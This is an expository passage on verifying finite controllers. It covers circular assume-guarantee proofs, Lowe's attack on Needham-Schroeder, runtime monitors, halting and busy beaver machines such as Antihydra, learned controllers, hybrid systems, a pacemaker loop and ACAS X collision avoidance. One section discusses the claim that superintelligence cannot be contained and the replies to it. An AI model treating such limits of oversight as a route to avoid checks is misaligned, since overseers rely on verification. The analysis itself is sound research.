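The first program keeps c at 0 if d stays at 0, and the second keeps d at 0 if c stays at 0. Together, these guarantees ensure that both variables always equal 0. The reasoning is circular but valid, because one variable would have to change first, and the program that changed it would be breaking its guarantee while its assumption still held.

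Now take the claim that both variables eventually equal 1. The two conditional statements are again correct, since each program will copy a 1 if the other supplies it. But neither program ever supplies one, so both variables stay at 0 forever. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, so there is no moment at which one program fails first, and the two proofs together do not establish the claim. A crossing could get stuck in the same way if a signal held every train until the gate was down, but the gate came down only after a train had passed the signal.

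Safety properties can have this problem in practice too. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* (Agarwal, Hylander et al., 2015) describes part of a chip that sends packets to another part, which stores them in a buffer with room for eight. A four-bit counter counts the packets in the buffer. The check on the receiver assumes that the sender never pushes the count above eight.

Suppose the receiver has a bug and removes a packet from an empty buffer. The counter then wraps from 0 to 15, which violates the assumption about the sender on the next step. Some commercial tools discard any run that can't continue without violating an assumption. They would discard the run that contains the bug and report as proven that the receiver never takes a packet from an empty buffer. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rewording the assumption so that it forbids the sender to send only when the count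 is exactly eight. The faulty run then stays in the search, and the tool can report it.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

A three-message security protocol went unbroken for 17 years, although the attack that eventually broke it needs only six messages. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, designed it so that two parties on a network, here called Alice and Bob, could confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a secret key, without which nobody can decrypt it. Each also generates a nonce, a random number for use in a single session. The full protocol has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys from a server. If {…}Bob means text encrypted with Bob's public key, the other three are:

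1. Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice}Bob
2. Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb}Alice
3. Alice → Bob: {Nb}Bob

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that Bob sent it. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when Nb comes back.

Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who had access to every communication path and could copy, alter, replay or invent messages. Needham (2000) recalled in *Keynote Address* that they treated everything around the participants as "thoroughly wicked" but assumed that the people were honest and the programs correct.

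A later proof kept this division. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) used a formal logic to derive what each party to the Needham-Schroeder protocol is entitled to believe after each message. It concluded that Alice and Bob end up with each other's public keys and with secrets they can use to recognize each other. The analysis allowed for hostile outsiders but, as the paper states, not for untrustworthy participants. The next part of the paper describes an attack on a different protocol, X.509, in which an intruder gets an honest party to open a session with the intruder. The paper does not report a similar attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

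Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), gave the intruder one further power, that of being an ordinary user of the network with whom others might choose to communicate. The model was very small: Alice could start one session, Bob could answer one, and the intruder began with a single nonce. FDR, a model checker, searched it and found this run:

1. Alice → intruder: {Na, Alice}Intruder
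2. Intruder, posing as Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice}Bob
3. Bob → Alice, intercepted by the intruder: {Na, Nb}Alice
4. Intruder → Alice: {Na, Nb}Alice
5. Alice → intruder: {Nb}Intruder
6. Intruder, posing as Alice → Bob: {Nb}Bob

The intruder can't decrypt the third message and forwards it to Alice. Alice takes it for the intruder's own reply, decrypts it and sends back Nb in a form that the intruder can read. Bob then accepts the intruder as Alice. Bob received exactly what he would have received in an honest session with Alice, so the two situations are another indistinguishable pair.

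Canetti, Meadows and Syverson point out in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (2002) that Needham and Schroeder assumed people would only try to communicate securely with parties they trusted, and that the attack requires Alice to contact an untrusted party first. It would therefore be a little unfair to call the 1978 design a mistake. Researchers later adopted a standard model in which some users are corrupt and honest users can't tell which, so the same protocol had to work in an environment its designers had excluded.

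The repair adds Bob's name to the encrypted part of the second message. When the intruder forwards that message, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects the intruder's and stops. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in the small model. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system, with more users and sessions, would imply an attack on the small one, so the finite search supports the same conclusion for systems of any size.

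Lowe lists the new proof's assumptions, one of which is that an intruder can't alter an encrypted message without the key. The proof therefore doesn't cover encryption methods that let an intruder split a long message into valid pieces. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later replaced an idealized assumption about encryption with a more realistic one. They proved the repaired protocol secure against arbitrary active attacks, provided that the implementation uses standard cryptographic methods that are provably secure.

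### Monitoring an assumption while the system runs

A defender of enumerated controllers can reasonably reply that designers could write the assumption down and have a program watch for violations. This is easy for the gate. If at most one train is ever between the sensors, *approach* can never arrive while the controller is in DOWN, so a monitor can raise an alarm whenever it does. In the two-train run, this happens at step 3, two steps before the danger. The monitor could then hold the gate down and set the railway signals to red. The faulty sensor that fires twice would trigger the same alarm, but the unnecessary delay is acceptable.

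Lowe's repair works in much the same way. The extra name in the message lets Alice check during each session something she had to assume in the original protocol.

However, a monitor can only react to the inputs it receives, so the argument about indistinguishable environments applies to it as well. A monitor connected only to the train sensors can't detect that the arm is stuck. No program that watched only Bob's messages could have detected the attack on the original protocol.

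Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, proved a precise result of this kind for controllers with limited memory in finite, partly hidden environments. Merging all the situations that no controller in a given class can tell apart loses nothing as long as the goal depends only on what the controller observes and does. If the goal depends on the hidden state, the guarantee is only approximate and can be empty. It is empty in Tiger, a standard test problem in which opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the door with the tiger behind it loses 100. The penalty depends on where the tiger is, which the sequence of observations doesn't reveal. Safety at the crossing likewise depends on where the trains and the arm are.

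Some violations are detected too late. If the *approach* sensor fails completely, the controller stays in UP while the train crosses the open road, and the first sign of the failure is a *leave* signal that arrives in UP. A monitor can detect that this is impossible under the assumptions, but only after the train has gone through. A monitor is useful only if it detects the violation while there is still a safe action to take.

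A monitor can never catch a violation of a liveness assumption, such as that every train eventually leaves, because it observes only a finite run. In practice, an engineer would substitute a deadline, such as ten minutes, which a monitor can check. But the proof then has to rest on the deadline instead, and a slow freight train may set off the alarm.

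## Finite controllers with unlimited memory outside them

A gate controller that counts trains can handle a second train, and a third if its counter goes that high. How high the counter needs to go depends on the railway. If the environment has no limit, premise 2 may require checking infinitely many cases even though the controller has only a few states. A short proof sometimes covers them all, but no method works for every system.

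### Unlimited trains

Suppose a crossing has as many tracks as one likes, so that any number of trains can be on it at once. The controller has N states, each of which holds the gate either up or down, and its inputs are still *approach*, *leave* and *none*. It has two requirements. The gate must be down whenever a train is on the crossing, and if the crossing is empty and no train comes, the gate must sooner or later be up. No finite controller meets both, whatever N is:

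1. For each k from 0 to N, consider a run in which k trains approach one after another. During the next N steps, all k trains move onto the crossing and stop there, and the controller receives only *none*.
2. That makes N + 1 runs, but the controller has only N states. Two of the runs, one with i trains and one with a larger number j, must therefore leave it in the same state.
3. Now i trains leave in both runs. The controller receives the same inputs from the same state, so it passes through the same states in both.
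4. In the run with i trains, the crossing is now empty, so after some number of *none* inputs the gate must be up. In the other run the gate is up at the same step, with j − i trains still on the crossing.

Step 2 uses the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. By the same argument, a line with at most M trains requires at least M + 1 states. A counter from 0 to M, like the one for the parking garage, has exactly M + 1.

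Each requirement is easy to meet alone. A gate that is always closed meets the first however many trains come, but it is useless. A more useful compromise is to count up to M trains and, if another arrives, lock the gate closed until somebody resets it. Some safety properties can therefore be proved for an unlimited environment, but this design sometimes keeps the gate closed when it could open.

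Another solution is to give the controller an endless strip of paper to write on. It could make a mark for each train that approaches, erase one for each train that leaves, and raise the gate when no marks remain. The controller would need only a handful of states, and its table would still be short and complete. But the marks affect what the system does later, so they are part of the state of the closed loop, which now has infinitely many states.

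### A short table and an endless tape

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite controller of this kind. Its strip, called the tape, consists of cells that each hold a symbol, usually 0 or 1. At each step the controller reads one cell, and its table gives a symbol to write there, a move of one cell left or right, and a next state. The tape is the controller's environment because it supplies the controller's inputs and the controller's actions change it. The machine halts if it reaches a table entry with no instruction.

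"The machine never reaches the empty entry" is a safety property. An exhaustive search could settle such a property for the gate because the list of reachable states had to stop growing, but with an endless tape the list may grow forever.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no other method works in every case either. Suppose a program H could always correctly output whether any given program halts on any given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". When D receives its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

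A problem like this is undecidable, meaning that no single program can correctly answer all of its infinitely many cases. The term applies to the whole collection of cases, not to any one machine, because for any one machine either the program that always prints "halts" or the program that always prints "runs forever" gives the right answer, though people may not know which.

Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every property of a program's input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. The paper classes safety as a property of behavior. A list of a controller's states is a description, so the theorem doesn't rule out checking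 it.

The stuck arm in the previous section caused trouble because the controller had no information about it. A blank tape's response to every action is known exactly, and the difficulty comes entirely from how much the tape can hold.

### How soon the difficulty starts

Even a controller with few states can behave in ways that are hard to determine. Among the n-state, two-symbol Turing machines that halt when started on a tape of zeros, let S(n) be the largest number of steps any of them takes. Tibor Radó introduced this function in 1962 as part of his busy beaver game. No program computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could solve the halting problem for these machines by running each n-state machine for S(n) steps, because any machine still running after that will never halt.

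| States | Longest halting run, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 |

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves the five-state value in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. There are 21^10, or about 1.7 × 10^13, five-state machines. The proof reduces these to 181,385,789 by filling in table entries only when a run reaches them, then decides whether each remaining machine halts.

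One can prove that a machine halts by running it until it does. Most of the proofs that a machine runs forever use the same idea as the search of the gate. They describe a set of configurations (each a state, a head position and the contents of the tape) that includes the starting configuration but no halting one, and show that no step leads out of the set. The set may be infinite as long as its description is short. The general methods all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

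In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state busy beaver value, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state one. Hundreds of people, using a great deal of computing, have since solved the halting problem for all machines with up to five states and two symbols, though the problem is undecidable in general.

The six-state case is much harder. In the table, 10↑↑b stands for a tower of b tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), or 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Read from the right, the expression starts with a tower slightly more than eight tens high. The value of that tower is the height of a second, whose value is the height of a third. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), it is physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation. The machine that runs for this long, which a contributor known as mxdys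 found in June 2025, has a transition table of only twelve entries.

According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the community that solved the five-state case, 1,303 six-state machines were undecided on 30 October 2026. Some of these belong to groups whose members are known to either all halt or all run forever, and counting each group once leaves 608. BusyBeaverWiki's corresponding count for November 2025 was 1,416. Part of the drop came from recognizing more of these equivalences, but progress also sped up in September 2026, which BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes largely to AI solvers.

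### Antihydra

One of the undecided machines, Antihydra, has the following table. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, B | write 1, right, A |
| B | write 0, left, C | write 1, left, E |
| C | write 1, left, D | write 1, left, C |
| D | write 1, left, A | write 0, left, B |
| E | write 1, left, F | write 1, right, E |
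| F | no instruction | write 0, right, A |

Antihydra halts only if it reads a 0 in state F. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* proves that this question is equivalent to one about ordinary arithmetic. Start with the number h = 8 and a counter c = 0, then repeat two steps:

1. If h is even, add 2 to c. If h is odd, subtract 1 from c.
2. Add half of h to h, rounding the half down.

Antihydra halts if and only if c reaches −1, which would require h to have taken more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

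| h | Even or odd | c afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | even | 2 |
| 12 | even | 4 |
| 18 | even | 6 |
| 27 | odd | 5 |
| 40 | even | 7 |
| 60 | even | 9 |
| 90 | even | 11 |
| 135 | odd | 10 |

The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. In both cases the next operation depends on whether the current number is even or odd, and nobody has found a way to predict which it will be far ahead.

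If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails in fair coin flips, c would rise by about a half per step on average. After 2^38 steps, or about 275 billion, c is above 2^37, which is consistent with that average. Under the same assumption, the chance that c would ever fall from there to −1 is below 10^−28,000,000,000. Hardly anyone expects Antihydra to halt. But the sequence is not random, and no proof rules out a very long stretch of mostly odd numbers. The problem was still open at the end of October 2026.

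Antihydra therefore has a completely enumerated controller and a completely known environment, and people can explain exactly what the machine does at every stage. Even so, nobody has established whether its precisely defined safety property holds.

AI systems have begun to produce this kind of understanding. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini models to study undecided machines. The system ran each machine, looked for patterns on its tape, and proposed rules that summarize many steps at once. For eleven six-state machines with no earlier published analysis, it found rules like Antihydra's and proved them exact in the proof checker Lean. Each proof replaces a question about a machine with one about arithmetic, and all eleven arithmetic questions are still open. Dos Santos and colleagues mention John Conway's 1972 theorem that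 a general class of Collatz-like problems is undecidable, but rightly add that this doesn't make it impossible to prove whether a particular machine halts.

Somewhat larger tables do reach that point. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts if and only if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would refute Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. Another, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard list of axioms for set theory, and halts if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can't prove that this machine runs forever unless ZF is inconsistent. Anyone could check that the machine's table has all 1,496 entries and still have no proof from these axioms that it never halts.

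### Learned controllers on an unbounded grid

The same limits apply to neural networks with unbounded external memory. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trained small networks to act as controllers on an endless grid. At each step the controller reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves. The training data recorded what a hand-designed expert controller read, wrote and did, but not its internal states.

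Some of the networks learned schoolbook addition from examples with at most three digits and then added 5,000-digit numbers correctly. Good results on long inputs don't prove that a network is correct on every input. Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller for binary addition that matches the expert on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It has only 14 states, compared with the expert's 11, so a controller doesn't have to be large or strange to make this kind of error.

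They also proved that no program can compute a sufficient testing length for every pair of such controllers, meaning a length L such that if the two behave identically on all inputs up to length L, they behave identically on every input. A suitable L always exists. If the controllers never differ, any length is enough, and if they do differ, the length of the shortest input that separates them is enough.

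The proof starts from the halting problem. In a simple version, two controllers each simulate the same arbitrary Turing machine for as many steps as their input is long. They act identically unless the machine halts within that many steps, in which case one writes a 0 and the other a 1. If a program could compute L for any such pair, testing both controllers on all inputs up to length L would show whether the machine ever halts.

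Exact proofs are still possible for particular controllers. Papazov and colleagues extracted finite tables from their trained networks and obtained eight proofs, each showing that a table matches its expert on every valid input, whatever its length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. Each proof matches the controller's states to stages of the expert's procedure, then shows that every allowed step preserves the match. This is the same induction that covered all runs of the gate. The proofs apply to the tables, and extending them to the networks requires further assumptions, which experiments support.

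One of the eight cases is a universal interpreter, a controller that reads the description of any Turing machine from the grid and runs that machine. The expert controller has 15 states and nine symbols, so its table has 135 entries. A network with 4,335 parameters learned the task from 75 examples covering five programs, and the table extracted from the network provably simulates every binary Turing machine on every nonempty binary input.

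This proof is as complete as a proof about a controller can be, but it leaves the closed loop as unpredictable as before. The interpreter's behavior depends more on what is written outside it when it works better. If someone writes Antihydra's table on the grid, the interpreter will follow it faithfully, and nobody knows whether it will stop.

Zekri and colleagues' proof that a language model is a finite Markov chain covers the model and its limited window of text, but not any outside storage. A model that can also save unlimited text elsewhere and fetch it later is a finite controller with an endless tape. To act as a universal computer, it only has to follow a small table like the interpreter's without mistakes. Papazov and colleagues cite several earlier proofs that neural networks can be universal, including *Autoregressive large language models are computationally universal* (Schuurmans,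 Dai and Zanini, 2024).

### Families of finite systems

A question about an infinite family of systems can be undecidable even if every system in it is finite. Any Turing machine defines such a family, in which system k is the same machine on a tape of exactly k cells and stops with an error if it needs more. Each system is finite, so a search can determine whether it reaches the machine's halting state. But a run that halts uses only finitely many cells, so at least one system in the family reaches that state exactly when the original machine halts on an endless tape. Since no program can decide whether every Turing machine halts, no program can decide for every such family whether any of its systems reaches the halting state.

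Manufacturers face questions of this form when customers can choose the size of a design. An engineer might check a signalling system for two, three and four crossings and want to conclude that it works for any number. For one protocol, Lowe proved by hand that an attack on a large network implies an attack on the small model, so checking the small model also covered larger networks.

If an infinite family is regular enough, a program can check it automatically. *CTL\* Model Checking on Infinite Families of Finite-State Labeled Transition Systems* (Pettinau and Matheja, 2026) gives an algorithm for families generated by a graph grammar, a finite set of rules for replacing parts of a diagram with larger pieces. One such grammar generates chains of every length. The algorithm decides whether all, some, or infinitely many members of a family satisfy a property written in CTL\*, a logic that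 includes both LTL and CTL. It works because, for any one property, the surroundings of a piece can affect the result in only finitely many ways. The algorithm took seconds on simple families.

### Real machines and finite couplings

An engineer may object that no real computer has an endless tape. This is true, and it makes halting decidable, because a machine with finite memory must eventually halt, run out of room or repeat a configuration. But the number of configurations grows very fast, as with state explosion. A machine with six states and 100 binary cells has

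6 × 100 × 2^100 ≈ 7.6 × 10^32

configurations, where the factor of 100 is the number of positions the head can be in. At a billion per second, visiting them all would take about 2 × 10^16 years.

That is only the worst case, and many machines settle much sooner. Antihydra's rule implies that the machine runs off a 100-cell tape within 11,000 steps, which a laptop can confirm almost instantly. This answers the question for 100 cells but reveals almost nothing about a longer tape. The twelve entries also don't specify what the machine does when it runs out of tape. Limiting the memory therefore replaces a hard mathematical problem with an assumption about the environment, and someone has to make sure that no memory is added later.

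Another objection is that a controller may use only a small part of what its environment could do. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the environment holds one hidden bit. Action 0 replaces the bit with a fresh coin flip, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After either action, the controller receives a reading of the bit that is sometimes wrong.

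To predict the next reading as well as possible, an observer has to track how likely the bit is to be 1. If 10% of readings are wrong, one reading of 1 after a coin flip makes the odds 9 to 1, a second makes them 81 to 1, and a third 729 to 1. A controller that chose action 1 forever could produce infinitely many odds, so a model that allows for every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states.

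A three-state controller that flips the coin, leaves the bit alone once or twice, and then flips again allows at most three readings between flips, so only finitely many odds can arise. The closed loop therefore has a finite model, even though the unrestricted environment does not. The gate would also have a finite model if a signalling system never admitted more than two trains, because its controller would then need only three states, however many trains the railway owned.

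This is a good answer when someone can prove that the coupling stays finite. The proof covers only that controller, and a replacement that left the bit alone indefinitely would need a new analysis. There is also no general test for finiteness. Any Turing machine can be altered to mark one more cell after every step, and the altered version stays within a finite stretch of tape only if the original halts. A program that could always tell whether a coupling is finite would therefore solve the halting problem.

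### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem directly to AI safety. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that takes a program R and its input D, always finishes, and correctly outputs whether running R on D would harm humans. Their proof that no such function exists has three steps:

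1. For any Turing machine T and input I, write a program that first runs T on I in isolation and then performs an action that harms humans.
2. This program does harm if and only if T halts on I.
3. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, and it applies to any harmful action a program could carry out. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and that its inputs include everything a universal Turing machine could run. They conclude that no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether the superintelligent machine will do harm.

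*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular programs, which they can write to be easy to verify. They could also design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs as subroutines. Similarly, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models and proposes building systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned.

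Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that restricted classes of programs can't help, because a superintelligence will be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), will have powerful sensors, and will take the state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak, because the gate controller is still a table with six rows when written in Python, which is Turing-complete. The point about the world is stronger, because any proof about such a system depends on assumptions about an environment that nobody can fully describe. But that is the difficulty with premise 2 from the previous section, and it would remain even if the halting problem were easy to solve.

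The theorem rules out a checker that is always right and always reaches a verdict. It still allows a checker that permits a program only if it finds a proof of safety and refuses everything else. If its definition of harm is right, such a checker never permits a harmful program, but it will refuse some harmless ones. How many it refuses depends on which programs people want to run, and computability theory doesn't settle that.

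Universality is also a poor indicator of danger. The interpreter that Papazov and colleagues trained is universal, but it can't hurt anyone, because its only actions are to write symbols on a grid and move around. One can verify this from its table without knowing anything about the programs it will run. The same reasoning would apply to a superintelligence only if someone could list actions that are harmless in every combination, which is much harder for a system that talks to people or writes software.

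Busy beavers provide some evidence for each side. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016 preprint) illustrates the difficulty of containment with about 40 five-state machines that nobody had classified. Proofs now classify all of them, which supports the view that enough work can settle what particular programs do. On the other side, Antihydra, which nobody designed to be hard to predict, turned up when people went through the possible six-state tables. That is some evidence against CSER's claim that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra's outcome may yet prove predictable, but tables this small can evidently produce very hard questions by accident.

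Designers who want to stay within a decidable class therefore have to enforce that restriction, especially in systems that write and run new programs. Melo and colleagues propose a halting constraint, which would guarantee that the AI always reaches a final state in finite time. A simple time limit can achieve this, but it does not determine what a program will do before it stops, and a program can open a gate in front of a train in a single step.

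## Finite controllers that steer physical systems

In the gate model, a train jumps from Far to Near and from Near to On, but a real train passes through every point in between, at a speed that may vary. Premise 2 then requires a check that covers infinitely many positions and speeds, even if the controller has two states and nothing outside it can grow without limit. Researchers have developed several ways to do this and often test them on aircraft collision avoidance.

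### Modes and differential equations

A hybrid system combines discrete modes with quantities that change continuously. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, define its state as a pair (v, x), where v is one of finitely many modes and x is a list of real numbers. During a flow, the mode stays the same and x changes according to that mode's law of motion, usually a differential equation:

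dx/dt = f_v(x)

A jump changes the mode and may also change some of the numbers in x. It is possible only when x meets a stated condition. The thermostat described earlier is a simple hybrid system. Its modes are heating and cooling, x is the room temperature, and it jumps at 22 and 18 degrees.

Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a water tank with a valve. In one valve position, the level falls by 2 to 4 centimeters per second, and in the other it rises by 1 to 3. If the level starts at 50 centimeters, falls for five seconds and then rises for five, it is between 30 and 40 centimeters after the fall and between 35 and 55 after the rise. Infinitely many levels are possible at each of these points, but the lowest and highest are enough to describe them all. A search can therefore handle whole sets of states at once, as symbolic model checking does.

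Whether such a search always reaches an answer depends on the laws of motion. Henzinger and colleagues proved that a program can decide reachability for every system in which each continuous variable has fixed limits on its rate of change, provided two conditions hold. The system must never compare variables with different rate limits, and it must give a variable a new value whenever its limits change. Timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same rate, meet both conditions. The tank fails the second because turning the valve changes the limits on how fast the water level can change but doesn't reset the level.

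Without either condition, the general problem is undecidable. Adding just one stopwatch (a clock that can pause) to a timed automaton is enough to make it undecidable. The proof uses hybrid systems to simulate a machine with two unlimited counters, for which the halting problem is undecidable. In a typical version, a clock value of 2 × (1/2)^u represents a count of u, so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Adding one to the count halves the clock value.

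The clock never has to go far above 2, but its unlimited precision lets it store what the endless tape stored in the previous section. No real clock could store counts this way for long. If the unit is a second, a count of 60 is stored as less than two billionths of a billionth of a second. As with Turing machines, the undecidability applies to the whole class of models, so a particular tank or train may still be easy to analyze.

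### A pacemaker and a heart

A controller that uses only timers can still cause harm through its environment. A dual-chamber pacemaker monitors the atrium, an upper chamber of the heart. If the ventricle below does not beat within a fixed delay after an atrial beat, the pacemaker stimulates it. The pacemaker then does not respond to atrial signals for a short period.

Suppose the delay is 200 milliseconds and the pacemaker ignores the atrium for 250 milliseconds after each ventricular beat. In some hearts, an electrical signal can also travel backward, from the ventricle to the atrium. If this takes 300 milliseconds, a single extra ventricular beat can start a loop:

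1. The signal from the ventricle reaches the atrium after 300 milliseconds, when the pacemaker is monitoring it again.
2. The pacemaker treats the signal as an ordinary atrial beat, waits 200 milliseconds and stimulates the ventricle.
3. The new ventricular beat sends another signal backward, and the cycle repeats.

Each cycle takes 500 milliseconds, so the heart beats 120 times a minute, even if the patient is asleep. Cardiologists call this endless-loop tachycardia. The pacemaker follows its rules at every step, so a check of those rules alone would find nothing wrong. A closed-loop check would find the rhythm, but only if the model of the heart allowed signals to travel backward.

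A patient climbing stairs with a natural atrial rate of 120 beats a minute would produce exactly the same timings, so the controller can't tell these two environments apart either. Lengthening the period in which it ignores the atrium to 350 milliseconds would break the loop. But the pacemaker could then respond to at most one atrial beat every 550 milliseconds, or about 109 a minute, which is too slow for the patient on the stairs.

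### The ACAS X table

Collision avoidance depends on the aircraft's positions and speeds, not just on timers. The US Federal Aviation Administration designed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the older system that advises airline pilots. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its designers computed a large table in advance, using a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move. For each sampled situation, the table holds a score for every advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". In flight, the system issues the advisory with the best score.

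Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, analyzed the aircraft's continuous motion separately from the table. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which following it can't lead to a near collision. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover for hybrid systems. A program then compared the formulas with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 of its points.

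With a pilot who takes three seconds to respond, about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. At each of these, the formulas could be used to prove some other advisory safe, but not the one in the table. The remaining 97.7% are not all safe, because they include points at which no advisory could be proved safe, such as when two aircraft are flying head-on and are already too close to maneuver.

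Some of the advice appeared to create a danger. In one case, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. If both continued, the aircraft would pass about 1,000 feet above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". The aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder passes within 67 feet of its altitude. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the development team then began to improve.

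Many of the other counterexamples were less serious than they looked. The analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. When *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for one later correction, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot was assumed to maneuver.

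Even a check of every entry in the table doesn't cover everything the table can advise. The aircraft's actual situation usually lies between the sampled points, so the system interpolates the scores. With made-up scores for three advisories, this can happen:

| Advisory | Score at one point | Score halfway | Score at the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
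| No action | 6 | 6 | 6 |

"No action" wins halfway between the points, though it wins at neither of them, so checking both entries would miss this result. Jeannin and colleagues enumerated the whole table, but it did not include every situation, which is why they describe their comparison as a thorough test "but not a verification".

The proofs also assume perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses severely restricted the intruder's maneuvers, which limits what those analyses guarantee in real encounters. Mitsch and Platzer both worked on the 2016 analysis.

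### ACAS Xu: good properties and a bad loop

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, orders turns instead of climbs and descents. Its rule table was so large that researchers proposed compressing it by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. It selects a network based on its previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The controller keeps only the previous advisory from one step to the next, so it has five states.

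Researchers proved many properties of the individual networks. One requires that the network output a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still uses the networks as a benchmark for open-loop properties like this one. But the turn can come too late or go the wrong way, and the system might reverse it a second later. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of turns and on how both aircraft move.

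Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop. The gate search started from the initial state and worked forward. Theirs starts from collisions and works backward:

1. Quantize the state, which means rounding it to a grid before running a network. The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The rounded controller behaves like a large lookup table, so the search only has to run the networks and never has to analyze their insides.
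2. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the same point, flying east. There are 4 cells for the drone's position, 11 for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the drone's heading, 5 for the last advisory and 2 for whether the relative altitude is changing. This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 sets.
3. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. While the turn rate is fixed, the equations of motion are linear and reversible, so the calculation is exact.
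4. Run the networks on every rounded state in the earlier set. Keep only the states in which a network orders the turn that leads to the collision.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If no states are left, nothing leads to that collision. If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range, the search has found a complete run from a normal start to a collision.
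6. Replay the run on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, make the grid finer and search again.

The last step is necessary because rounding changes the controller, so a collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original one. Over the full range of speeds, however, the search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute.

In one of these runs, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this.

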